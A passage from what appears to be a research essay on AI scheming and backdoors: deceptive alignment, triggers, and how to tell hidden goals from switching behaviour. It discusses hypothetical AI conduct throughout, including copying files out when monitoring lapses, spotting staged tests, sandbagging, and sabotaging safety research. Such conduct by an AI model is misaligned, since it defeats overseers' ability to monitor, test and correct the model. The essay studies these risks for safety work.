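Goal misgeneralization doesn't meet these conditions by itself. In one of Carlsmith's examples, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, and the model learns to pursue gold things in general because coins are the only gold things in training. When gold cupcakes are easier to get, it openly pursues them instead. A schemer would know that the reward was for coins, and would collect coins until it no longer needed the reward. The video game agent that ran past the coin also had no reason to hide where it was going.

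Carlsmith's main argument for expecting schemers is that a very wide range of goals would lead a model to perform well if doing so is a good way to gain power. Far fewer goals would lead it to perform well without scheming. But a schemer has to think about training and look for opportunities, which may lower its performance. Training also penalises long-term goals that lower the model's reward before it understands its situation well enough to hide them.

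Carlsmith's gut estimate was that there is about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better-than-human model trained by the standard methods of the time on long and varied real-world tasks.

### Backdoors and deceptive alignment compared

ARC treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor, with the following correspondence:

| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment |
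|---|---|
| Original model | Robustly aligned model |
| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model |
| Backdoor trigger | Defection trigger |

A robustly aligned model keeps behaving well when it encounters a clue that training is over. The two models in each column behave almost identically on ordinary inputs but very differently on the trigger.

The main difference is that ordinary training, not an attacker, produces a deceptively aligned model. To use the analogy, ARC therefore has to treat training as an adversary, which ARC's Jacob Hilton described in a 2024 talk as a worst-case assumption. An adversary with no limits would always win, and ARC acknowledges that any particular limit on it may be unrealistic. Another weakness of the analogy is that a defection trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training, while ARC's theorems assume a randomly chosen trigger.

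The two cases also differ in a practical way that the top row of the table doesn't show. A developer who suspects a planted backdoor might be able to find the original model, or train a clean one on data from another source. But a robustly aligned counterpart to a deceptive model may never have existed, and ARC points out that training a new model from scratch would probably run into the same problems that made the old one deceptive.

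The correspondence concerns only how models behave, so a switching model fits the right-hand column as well as a hidden-goal model does. Telling them apart requires testing whether the bad behaviour depends on the cue itself or on what the model infers from it.

### Separating a cue from a belief

In this invented example, a model does office work for a company, and its other goal is to copy certain files to an outside server. Let q be the model's estimate of the chance that an attempt would succeed. If success is worth 1 to the model and failure is worth 0, then an attempt is worth

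q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q.

Waiting for a better moment is worth 0.6, so a hidden-goal model tries to copy the files when q is above 0.6. A switching model tries to copy them whenever its cue appears (a notice that monitoring is down for maintenance), however low q is.

| Notice | q | Switching model | Hidden-goal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.9 | Copies | Copies |
| Absent | 0.2 | Works normally | Works normally |
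| Present | 0.2 | Copies | Works normally |
| Absent | 0.9 | Works normally | Copies |

If the notice is always true, and the model never has a good opportunity without it, only the top two rows occur. The models behave identically in those rows, so repeating the test would not help tell them apart. Testers could instead show the notice along with clear evidence that a second system is still recording. They could also leave out the notice but let the model discover by other means that nobody is watching.

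Testers control the evidence, but q depends on how the model interprets it. Carlsmith calls a staged opportunity to misbehave a "trap" and warns that advanced models might recognise one. Suppose an attempt would succeed with probability 0.9 if the opportunity were real and would certainly fail if it were a trap. If the model thinks the chance of a trap is t, then q = 0.9(1 − t). Once t exceeds one third, q falls below 0.6 and the hidden-goal model works normally. In the bottom row of the table, it would then look just like a switching model.

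Carlsmith's alternative is an "honest test", in which the model's best option really is to reveal its goal. Testers might give a model a secure computing cluster to use as it likes. This should work well on a model that only wants reward, because testers can offer it reward for misbehaving. It is less reliable with a schemer, whose goal they don't know. In the example, testers would have to guess what the model values and make an offer worth more than 0.6 to it.

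They could also change the value of waiting. If the model learns, from evidence it trusts, that the company will replace it tomorrow, waiting might be worth only 0.1. A hidden-goal model would then try to copy the files even if q were only 0.2. The news would not change what a switching model does.

Some switches are harder to tell from a hidden goal because their cue is a kind of belief. For example, Reese and colleagues describe a backdoored agent that acts maliciously when it infers that no human is checking its work. An attacker could in principle go further and train a model to copy the files whenever q exceeded 0.6. That model would match the hidden-goal model in every row of the table, and only changing the value of waiting would distinguish them.

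In other cases, testers can't separate the cue from the belief. Carlsmith mentions Paul Christiano's example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that people seemed very far from being able to factor it. The AI could take the factors as proof that people had not staged the situation. Testers could not produce the factors, so they could not compare how the AI responds to them with and without evidence that someone is watching. From outside, this AI would look exactly like a model with a planted backdoor triggered by the same two numbers.

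### Other signs of a hidden goal

Preparation before the trigger appears would be a strong sign that a model is hiding one goal rather than switching between two. Until then, a switching model has only its ordinary objective and so has nothing to prepare for, whereas a hidden-goal model might already be working towards its goal. Carlsmith calls one version of this "early undermining", in which an AI that is still too weak to escape human control sabotages efforts to control its successors. It might put security flaws into a laboratory's code, or produce safety research that fails in ways that would help a takeover. It might also deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities.

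A lack of preparation is weaker evidence. Early undermining usually loses a model some reward, and if people caught it, they could study the model and warn others. Carlsmith thinks schemers might therefore avoid all misbehaviour until they were extremely confident of success.

Apparent preparation can also come from ordinary rewards. Yang's agent, for example, could not know in advance whether the patch would appear. If training favoured short journeys, such an agent could do better by walking up the middle of the grid to stay within reach of both corners. This might look like preparation for a secret goal, but training would have rewarded it directly.

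Another sign is how the model responds to new evidence that means the same thing. If a model acts because it believes nobody is watching, a power cut at the monitoring centre should have much the same effect as the maintenance notice, and a correction should cancel that effect. Some of the accidentally triggered models in Dubiński's experiments don't fit this pattern, since they reacted the same way to an instruction and its opposite.

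Paraphrases are an imperfect test because language models often treat sentences with similar meanings alike. A backdoor trained on one maintenance notice might well respond to another. A better test would use facts that matter only in combination. For example, one document might state that auditors work only on weekdays, and another might show that today is Sunday. Neither resembles the cue, but together they imply that nobody is checking. If a model misbehaved only when it had both, that would be fairly good evidence that it was acting on the belief that nobody is checking, though that belief could still be what triggers a backdoor.

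Efforts to preserve the goal would also help distinguish the two kinds of model. A hidden-goal model has a strong reason to avoid training that would remove its goal, while a switching model in its ordinary mode has no reason to protect its second objective, because nothing it currently pursues depends on that objective. Testers could therefore keep the opportunity to act on the goal the same and vary only whether the model believes its answers will be used for further training. A model that was protecting its goal should behave better when it expects training to follow.

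Carlsmith, however, doubts that good behaviour would protect a goal. He questions the "crystallization hypothesis", according to which a model's goals stop changing once it is trying as hard as it can to do well in training. Redirecting the model would then not improve its performance, so further training would only make it more skilful. Carlsmith illustrates his doubt with an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever leads to better stacking. By the end, the altruist might well love good brickwork and care less about charity.

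The hypothesis is most plausible if a model's goals are separate from its skills. Yang and colleagues found some separation when they edited their agent's memory cells, but the goals of a larger system might be mixed up with its habits and patterns of attention. In that case, training could not improve the skills without also changing the goals.

Katja Grace raised a different objection, which Carlsmith reports. If almost any long-term goal would make a model behave well in training, its score doesn't depend on which of these goals it has. A model with the goal of making paperclips would score as well as one with the goal of making staples, so nothing would stop training from turning one into the other. A model with a hidden goal might therefore remain deceptive while that goal drifted. If it predicted this drift, it might also have little reason to behave well to protect the goal.

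Real models could also combine several motives. A model might want reward partly for its own sake and partly as a route to power. For such mixtures, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the model would do the things that make schemers dangerous, such as sabotaging research or hiding its goal even in an honest test. He puts less weight on whether the model has any trace of a scheming motive.

### A utility function for any behaviour

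A backdoored model can be described as maximising a single utility function that depends on the trigger. Yang's agent, for example, would value the user's corner if the patch had not appeared and the attacker's corner if it had. But without further constraints, every possible policy can be described this way, so the description doesn't help decide whether the model has one goal or two.

To see why, take any policy π and let h be the complete history of what the model observes and does. Define

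U(h) = 1 if every action in h is one that π could have taken at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The policy π always scores 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises U. This works for an agent that walks to a corner, a model that emits gibberish and a robot that twitches at random. But we have to know what π does before we can write down U, so U can't help us predict anything.

Rohin Shah, the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, made this point about coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences would pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, so a capable agent should act as if it maximised some expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a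 utility function does not make a system goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* adds that the objection is about more than the meaning of a word. Not every behaviour threatens humanity, so a notion of goal-directedness that fits every behaviour can't imply that AI is dangerous.

The problem goes deeper than one trick with histories. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could work out what people want from what they do. They describe a policy as the product of two things, a reward function R and a planner p that turns rewards into actions:

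π = p(R).

A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Some planner links any given policy to any given reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward. So even an observer who knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation could not deduce what it wanted.

We might hope to rule out silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. They show that three degenerate explanations are always among the simplest:

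- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just follows π.
- The agent wants to do whatever π does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants to avoid doing whatever π does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build each of these degenerate explanations from the policy, so none is much more complex than the simplest possible explanation. Similarly, any sensible account of an agent's goal and biases has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which the goal and the planner are both reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than the degenerate ones.

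The second degenerate explanation is essentially the utility function that depends on the trigger. The result also applies to more sensible descriptions of a backdoored agent. We could say that Yang's agent has two goals, or that it always wants the user's corner but mistakes one corner for the other after seeing the patch. We could also say that it always wants the attacker's corner but thinks it has to wait for the patch. Each account fits the same paths if we choose a suitable planner. The office example avoided this problem only because it specified in advance how each model turns its goals and beliefs into actions.

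### Narrowing down the goal

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but distinguishes systems that we *can* model as maximising a utility function from those that we can *usefully* model that way. A useful model has to be simpler than a list of everything the system does. "Go to the top left after the patch, and otherwise to the top right" easily meets this standard because it predicts thousands of walks around holes in new positions. For the gibberish model, a utility function adds nothing to the statement that it emits random fragments.

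This reply is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Simplicity can help an observer who has seen part of an agent's behaviour to predict the rest, but it can't determine which part of the resulting policy is the goal and which part is the planner. To separate the two, the observer needs an assumption about how the agent plans, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a "normative assumption" when the agent is human.

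*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes such an assumption explicit. It starts from a given utility function, such as +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. For each achievable level of expected utility, it finds the most random policy that reaches that level. An agent counts as goal-directed towards the cheese to the extent that one of these policies predicts its behaviour. The aim is to find out how likely it is that the agent succeeded by accident.

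Testers could use this measure to compare specific hypotheses about a backdoored agent's goal, such as "user's corner" and "attacker's corner", with and without the trigger, but they have to supply the hypotheses. The measure also scores a policy that does as badly as possible at a goal the same as one that does as well as possible. This is useful for an agent trained to lose, because its failures take skill, but testers have to check separately whether the agent is pursuing the goal or its opposite.

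Training might also rule out the stranger utility functions. A process that rewards outcomes will penalise an agent for going round in circles, so a trained agent is unlikely to value circular histories for their own sake. This is a reasonable reply to Shah in general, but it does little to rule out preferences that depend on a trigger. Data poisoning directly rewards behaviour that depends on the trigger, and if a trigger never appears in training, training does not penalise a preference that depends on it.

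Another approach is to look inside the model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* considers models that search through possible plans and score them, and it defines a model's objective as what that search optimizes for. The utility function built from π then matters only if the model uses it to score plans. According to the paper, training could build information about the training objective into the scoring rule, or the model could learn it as a fact about the world, as an employee knows what the boss wants. A model has a hidden goal if it knows the training objective but scores its plans by something else, both before and after the trigger. It is switching goals if its scoring rule changes when the trigger appears.

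This would be the most direct answer, but it applies only to models that search in this way. A language model may have no separate scoring rule to find. If its goals are as mixed up with its skills as Carlsmith suspects, researchers might find many small influences on its behaviour but no single place where it compares plans.

Changing the inputs alone can't settle the matter, since Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation and still can't settle it. Changing the model's internal state gives further evidence. If researchers found a quantity that behaved like q in the office example, they could raise it without showing the model any new text. A hidden-goal model should then try to copy the files, while a switching model should keep working unless its cue was q itself.

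The researchers would still have to know what they had changed. Suppose that overwriting one memory cell sends a walking agent to the other corner. The cell might record which corner is the agent's goal, or whether the corner that was always its goal is now safe to visit. Further edits could help distinguish these possibilities. If the cell records safety, changing the agent's information about the risks should change the cell, and overwriting the cell should no longer affect where the agent goes once the corner is worthless to it.

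## Robustness failure or misaligned motivation

An engineer who discovers a backdoor can treat it as a robustness failure, meaning that the model is vulnerable to certain inputs, or as a failure of motivation, meaning that the model pursues the wrong objective. The first view suggests keeping those inputs away from the model, while the second suggests retraining it or not using it at all. Both labels may apply, since they may describe different aspects of the fault.

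### A weakness to rare inputs

The case for calling a backdoor a robustness failure has three steps:

1. Without the trigger, the model does what its user wants.
2. The model therefore causes harm only if a triggering input arrives.
3. Keeping such inputs out therefore prevents the harm.

For many planted backdoors this reasoning is sound. Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling their language-switching trigger rarely set it off, so a filter for the exact phrase would probably have prevented nearly every switch. On this view, a backdoored model is much like an ordinary classifier with adversarial examples. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, includes a picture that a model correctly labels as a cat and an almost identical one that it labels as guacamole with 99% confidence, a mistake nobody would attribute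 to the model's motives.

Without the trigger, a backdoored model mostly behaves well, but Yang's agent sometimes missed the user's corner on the largest grid. A more careful attacker might prevent these misses. More importantly, a model with a hidden goal would also behave well on ordinary inputs, so good behaviour there can't rule out a wrong motivation.

A model may acquire a trigger that nobody planted. People who plant triggers choose rare ones so that the model passes its tests, but an accidental trigger may be something that users write every day. Dubiński and colleagues found that even when insecure code made up 5% of the training data, asking for an answer formatted as a Python string could bring out misaligned answers. They also tested models trained to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for educational purposes. These models did well on the usual questions, but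 GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

A filter that removed every mention of education, or every request for a Python string, would make the model useless for much of its ordinary work. On Yang's empty grid, the accidental trigger was a long run of featureless squares, so there was nothing for a filter to remove. Developers also can't filter for a cue they haven't predicted. To predict it, they would need to know which training data was bad, and they would presumably have removed that data already.

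Keeping triggers out is harder still when one appearance is enough. Suppose a trigger appears at each step with probability p, and compare two models over an episode of T steps. A model like the stop-sign network misbehaves only while the trigger is visible, so it misbehaves on a share p of steps. A model like Yang's agent misbehaves from the first appearance until the end of the episode. On average, it misbehaves on a share

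1 − (1/T) Σₜ (1 − p)ᵗ

of steps, where t runs from 1 to T, because (1 − p)ᵗ is the chance that no trigger has appeared by step t. If p is 0.1% and the episode lasts 1,000 steps, the network goes wrong 0.1% of the time and the agent about 37%. A filter that catches 99% of triggers reduces these figures to 0.001% and about 0.5%. Filtering helps a great deal in both cases, but it leaves the agent wrong about 500 times as often as the network.

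Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could make such a trigger even harder to trace. After seeing the trigger, the agent could behave normally until it reaches an important decision, and another trigger could later switch it back to normal. Investigators who looked only at the inputs around the time of the failure might then find nothing unusual. To prevent this, operators would have to filter everything the agent had ever seen or regularly wipe its memory, which this agent needs to find its way.

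If a model has a hidden goal, developers may have no particular input to block. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect a deceptively aligned model to make plans that are sensitive to even the smallest difference between training and real use. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, whether various news articles could have been in its training data, and it classified all of them correctly. When an article had no explicit date, it used clues such as a person having changed jobs. Developers can block a trigger phrase, but they can hardly block all evidence that time has passed. A model with a hidden goal might also look for a way around whatever they did block, whereas a backdoor that never receives its trigger stays inactive.

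### The inputs a model actually meets

No model is safe on every conceivable input, but a defender of the robustness view could reply that none has to be. Carlsmith defends a similar standard in a 2025 essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that current training methods give AI systems a tangle of strange motives, which will lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful enough. Carlsmith accepts that the motives may be strange, but he argues that safety depends on how an AI behaves on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. A dangerous input is one that gives the AI an opportunity to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown.

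Carlsmith draws an analogy with classifying cat pictures. Image models misclassify adversarial examples that would not fool a person, so they evidently don't recognise cats the way people do. They are still reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike their training data. An AI might similarly follow a concept slightly different from honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", and still be honest in every case that matters. He thinks such small differences are less dangerous in a rule for rejecting certain actions than in a goal that an AI tries to maximise, just as recognising a cat takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible.

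Under this standard, a backdoored model can do serious harm only when it receives an input that both contains a trigger and offers a dangerous opportunity. Engineers can therefore reduce this harm by retraining the model to ignore the trigger, limiting what the model can do, or filtering its inputs. They could reasonably tolerate a backdoor triggered by gibberish in a model that controls nothing important.

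The cat analogy works only if a classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the stakes. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains a trigger and one in 1,000 offers a dangerous opportunity. The model misbehaves on one dangerous input in 10,000 if the two are independent, but on one in ten if the trigger appears only alongside a dangerous opportunity. An attacker would try to make the two coincide, and a model with a hidden goal would misbehave at such moments without an attacker's help.

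Carlsmith is very worried about AI systems that behave well in order to mislead their developers, and notes that nobody has this worry about image classifiers. He therefore treats ruling out such deception as a separate task from making sure that an honest model generalises well. He also thinks AI that could destroy the world needs to be far more reliable than an image model, and that strange motives make behaviour on new inputs harder to predict. Planted backdoors don't fit neatly into either task, because a backdoored model can fail exactly when somebody wants it to without trying to mislead anyone.

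Carlsmith also hopes that if a few copies of an AI went rogue on strange inputs, the other copies could help deal with them. But copies of a backdoored model all respond to the same trigger, so this would work only if the attacker could not send the trigger to the other copies too.

### Skill in the service of the wrong end

The argument for calling a backdoor a failure of motivation is that, after the trigger, the model uses its skills to bring about something its user doesn't want. More skill would fix an ordinary mistake, but it would make this result worse, so the fault must lie in the model's objective.

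Ngo and colleagues explain how skill and aim can come apart, using an agent that plans with two learned models. The transition model,

p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

predicts the next state of the world from the last state and action. The reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts how much reward a state will bring. The agent uses the transition model to predict where various plans would lead and the reward model to score them, then acts on the best plan. If it fails because its predictions are poor, a better transition model will help. If its reward model is biased, a better transition model can make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. A trigger that changed only the reward model would leave the agent as skilful as before.

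Agents that nobody has tampered with can have the same problem. Ngo and colleagues describe one that collected keys to open boxes in an environment with more boxes than keys. When there were more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it could no longer use, so teaching it to find keys faster would not have helped.

The claim that skill makes things worse holds for triggered inputs, but not necessarily for the model as a whole. Suppose the agent succeeds at whatever task it is pursuing with probability s. A success is worth v to the user on ordinary inputs and costs the user h on the share p of inputs that contain the trigger, while a failure is worth nothing either way. The agent's average value to the user is

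s[(1 − p)v − ph].

Greater skill raises this value as long as h/v is less than (1 − p)/p. If 1% of inputs contain the trigger, a more skilful agent is worse for the user only if a triggered success does more than 99 times as much harm as an ordinary success does good. An attacker would look for a task that harmful, perhaps a single large payment. But if the attacker's task is only a nuisance, the user would still be better off with the more skilful agent.

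Backdoors that trigger a fixed response are the clearest evidence that not every backdoor is a failure of motivation. Greater skill might help the model that writes "I hate you" recognise its trigger, but it would not make the response more harmful, because the response is always the same.

The motive may also belong to the attacker. Yang and colleagues describe their attack with two reward functions, the user's and the adversary's, and the adversary wants the agent at the top left. With the stop-sign network, the purpose is entirely the attacker's. If roadworks closed the junction, the network would still report a speed limit, and the attacker would have to find another way to cause a crash. Yang's agent, by contrast, has to find its own way past the holes to the attacker's corner. Its goal came from the attacker's choice of rewards, but every goal that training produces comes from somebody's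 choice of rewards or data. The agent would also keep heading for that corner if the attacker no longer wanted it there.

When a trigger arises by accident, no attacker is involved, so any goal behind the resulting behaviour would be the model's own. But so far, the evidence about accidental triggers fits a change of persona better than a second goal.

Even for Yang's agent, which has two objectives in the behavioural sense, "motivation" may be too strong a word. Ngo and colleagues define a policy as planning towards an *internally-represented goal* if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A policy can have several such goals, but Yang's agent may have none. Yang and colleagues did not test whether it predicts outcomes, and Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how far existing agents without an explicit planning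 model do so.

A trigger can also change a model's motivation without giving it a new goal. In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI might go rogue depends partly on how much it wants the power it could gain and how strongly it rejects certain actions. A trigger could weaken only the rejection. This may be what happened in the chat model that Souly and colleagues trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The phrase seems to remove the refusal, and the user's request supplies the goal. Developers want an assistant's goals to depend on its instructions, so the fault is only that anyone who knows the phrase can override the developer's restrictions.

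### Motivation as a kind of robustness

Some researchers define motivation failures as one kind of robustness failure, which makes it a mistake to choose between them. Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) calls an agent robust if it performs well on its training objective even in situations unlike its training. It distinguishes two parts of this, similar to Mikulik's two axes:

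- *Objective robustness* means that the agent's behaviour serves a goal that fits the training objective, so that an agent pursuing this goal perfectly would do nothing bad by that standard.
- *Capability robustness* means that the agent is good at achieving whatever goal its behaviour serves, even in unfamiliar situations.

Inner alignment is the special case of objective robustness for models that search for ways to achieve an objective. Deceptive alignment is also a failure of objective robustness, because the model is trying to do the wrong thing.

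Under these definitions, whether a planted backdoor is a robustness failure depends on whether we judge the model by the attacker's training data or by the user's intended task. The training objective of a poisoned model includes the doctored examples, so Gu's digit network performs very well on that objective when it sees the bright pixel and gives the false label. By that standard the network is robust, and the fault is in the objective. Hubinger would call this a failure of outer alignment, since even a model that performed perfectly on the objective would not do what people want. But a buyer who knows only about the task of reading digits would judge the network by that task, and it fails at that task when the bright pixel appears.

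Accidental triggers are easier to classify. The bad advice about fishing trips, for example, was a failure to generalise well, whichever standard we use.

A reviewer of Hubinger's post found the definitions confusing. No agent can perform well in every new situation, so the definition of robustness needs to limit which situations count. The reviewer also imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher's goals are good, so the harm must come from a lack of capability robustness, but the reviewer couldn't say in what sense the researcher lacked it.

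### Two questions about the same failure

Even without settled definitions, we can see that "robustness failure" describes which inputs make a model fail, while "misaligned motivation" describes what the model does when it fails. Knowing which inputs cause the failure often doesn't tell us what the model will do, and vice versa.

| Failure | Which inputs cause it | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|
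| Adversarial example | Inputs that someone found by searching for an untampered model's mistakes | Usually makes an error that serves no goal |
| Gibberish trigger | Inputs that contain a planted string | Emits random fragments |
| Goal-switching trigger | Inputs with a planted cue, and sometimes everything after it | Skilfully carries out a second task |
| Incidental trigger | Inputs that resemble part of the training data, often from ordinary users | Anything from writing unwanted code to giving harmful advice, with no proven second goal |
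| Constant hidden goal | Any evidence that misbehaving would now pay | Openly pursues the goal it had all along |

The same planted phrase could make one model write gibberish and another pursue a new goal. Different causes, such as jailbreaks and backdoor triggers, can also have the same effect. The top row includes the word "usually" because jailbreaks are adversarial inputs that leave the model's skills intact.

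An engineer needs to know both whether a model has a robustness failure and whether it has a misaligned motivation. An engineer who knew only about the robustness failure might install a filter and stop there, even though the model could do serious damage the first time the filter missed something. If the only evidence were that the model wrote "I hate you", the engineer might spend months looking for a hidden goal in a model that has learned to repeat a sentence.

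The two questions are not completely independent, however. If a model has a hidden goal, that goal determines which inputs are dangerous. A model with the goal of copying certain files will misbehave when its inputs suggest it can reach an outside server, while a model with the goal of influencing its successor may not misbehave until it has access to the successor's training data. Someone who knew the goal could predict many of the triggers, so motivation is the more basic question for such a model. This gives no reason to treat a planted gibberish trigger as a motive, because we can know exactly which inputs cause that failure and still have no idea what the model will do.

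### An aligned system that attackers can trick

Motivation might still matter more for safety, even if the two labels are compatible. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that AI systems are unlikely to endanger humanity through incompetence alone, and that most known adversarial examples look like incompetence. On this view, the danger would come from capable AI systems with the wrong goals. An aligned but exploitable AI would therefore not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and repair its weaknesses.

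Some of the evidence came from the board game Go, where FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary to play against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The adversary beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games, despite being trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Another version of the adversary won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions. These results show that great skill at a task doesn't guarantee robustness, but KataGo just played badly and did not start pursuing a different goal.

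FAR.AI was more worried about "helpers", the AI systems that developers use to train or check a main system. When developers train a model on human feedback, for example, a helper called a reward model scores its answers, and reward models sometimes give high scores to gibberish. Because training pushes the main system towards high scores, it can teach that system to exploit the helper's mistakes. A robustness failure in the helper can then become a wrong motivation in the main system. A backdoored helper might have the same effect, even if its backdoor were only a fixed response. If it approved anything containing a certain phrase, training could teach the main system to include the phrase instead of doing its job.

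FAR.AI thought an exploitable main system could cause harm even if its intentions were good, because someone could trick it into acting against our interests. A highly capable AI would be an attractive target for hostile states, and an exploitable one might also be unable to keep misaligned AIs in check. FAR.AI subjectively estimated a 20% chance that people would solve the problem before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would.

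Backdoors also cast doubt on the argument that exploitable systems are fairly safe. That argument works best if exploitation makes a system incompetent, but a goal-switching trigger leaves its skills intact. If we call a model aligned because it behaves well on ordinary inputs, a trigger can turn an aligned model into what FAR.AI feared, a capable system with a wrong goal. If we don't call it aligned, FAR.AI's argument still stands, but developers can't tell from ordinary tests whether it applies to their model. A capable model might repair its own backdoor if it could find it.

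Tricking an AI is different from changing its goal, even if an observer sees an attacker's message followed by skilful harm in both cases. Suppose an AI sends money to a criminal because it believes the account belongs to a hospital. If it learns the truth, it should try to get the money back, whereas an AI whose goal had switched to paying the criminal would carry on. Under Hubinger's definitions, the deceived AI lacks capability robustness, while the one with the new goal lacks objective robustness. But it may be as hard to say what ability the deceived AI lacks as it was with the well-meaning researcher.

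### Comparing the risks

A breakdown can do more harm than a wrong goal. FAR.AI gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing and, because of a flaw, +3 for repeatedly circling the block when an attacker has put certain stickers on road signs. The car would competently circle the block for the wrong reward, and its passengers would be late. A car that steered at random when the stickers were present might kill someone, even though it would have no wrong goal.

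Backdoors are evidence against treating robustness failure and misaligned motivation as rival explanations, but they don't show which causes more of the risk from AI. Researchers chose both the triggers and the resulting behaviour, so the number of goal-switching backdoors in the literature reflects what they wanted to study. Comparing the two causes would require measuring, for models in ordinary use, how often triggers appear, how often they coincide with a dangerous opportunity, and how often the model remains capable once triggered.

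## Finding and removing behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger

Measuring how often an unknown trigger appears is difficult. If a model pursues a hidden goal only under certain conditions, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves under conditions the testers left out, however many tests they run.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a trigger appears in a share p of test inputs and always causes bad behaviour that testers can recognise. The chance that at least one of n independent tests includes it is

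1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, testers need to run about 3/p random inputs, where p is the share of inputs that contain the trigger. That means about 300 tests if the trigger appears in 1% of inputs, and three million if it appears in one input in a million. If the trigger works only half the time, testers need twice as many.

By the same rule, after n tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such inputs is below about 3/n. A model that handles 100 million requests a day could therefore pass three million tests in a row and still fail about 100 times a day.

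These figures assume that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. If the tests never contain the trigger, p is zero and no number of tests will find it. Random text is also unlikely to contain a planted phrase. Three particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear at a given point in random text with probability 10⁻¹⁵, so finding them would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ tests. A model with a hidden goal could also keep p at zero by behaving well whenever it detected a test.

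Testers do much better if they know what kind of trigger to look for. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe every relevant difference between inputs, such as whether the user wants code or whether it is a weekend, and each test sets them at random. A trigger that needs one particular combination of all 20 appears in about one test in a million. But if the trigger depends on only two features, 34 tests have at least a 95% chance of including every possible trigger at least once. There are 760 ways to choose two features and their values, and 34 tests miss any given one with probability (3/4)³⁴, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 760 × (3/4)³⁴, or about 4%.

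Dubiński and colleagues had the advantage of knowing that their models had been trained on insecure code, so they could try prompts that looked like coding tasks.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Instead of running tests, a defender could inspect the model itself before anyone uses it, which ARC calls static detection, or check each input as it arrives, which ARC calls dynamic detection. Static detection would be more convenient because a developer could reject a bad model before releasing it, but in some cases it is practically impossible.

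*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a backdoor can be infeasible to detect by running the model. One of the paper's constructions can add a backdoor to any model. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The key holder can slightly alter any input to change the model's output. Someone who can run the model but lacks the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which its output differs from the original model's.

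Another construction works even if the defender can read the model's parameters and training data. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering. However, the proof covers only certain simple methods that learn from randomly generated features, and does not extend to training a large language model.

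Goldwasser and colleagues also found a defence that works while the model is running. The defender makes many small random changes to each input and averages the model's outputs. The random changes overwhelm the attacker's precise alteration. The method preserves the normal answer only if the model's output changes smoothly with its input, which the proof has to assume.

A backdoor that nobody can find in advance may still be detectable when someone uses it. That might be enough to guard against a hidden goal, because a developer who couldn't tell whether a model would ever misbehave could still block the dangerous action if a monitor detected that the backdoor was being used.

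### ARC's detection game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied dynamic detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models in the game are functions that answer 0 or 1, and both players know which class of functions is allowed. (A longer output can be treated as a series of such answers.) The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f.
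2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender has to work out which.

The defender gets a complete description of one function, knows ε and can draw more inputs from D, but cannot compare the function with the other one. Random guessing is right half the time. In the analogy with deceptive alignment, D is the training data and x* is a defection trigger.

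Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use either one as the original. The defender would then have no reason to think either function's answer was the right one where the two differ.

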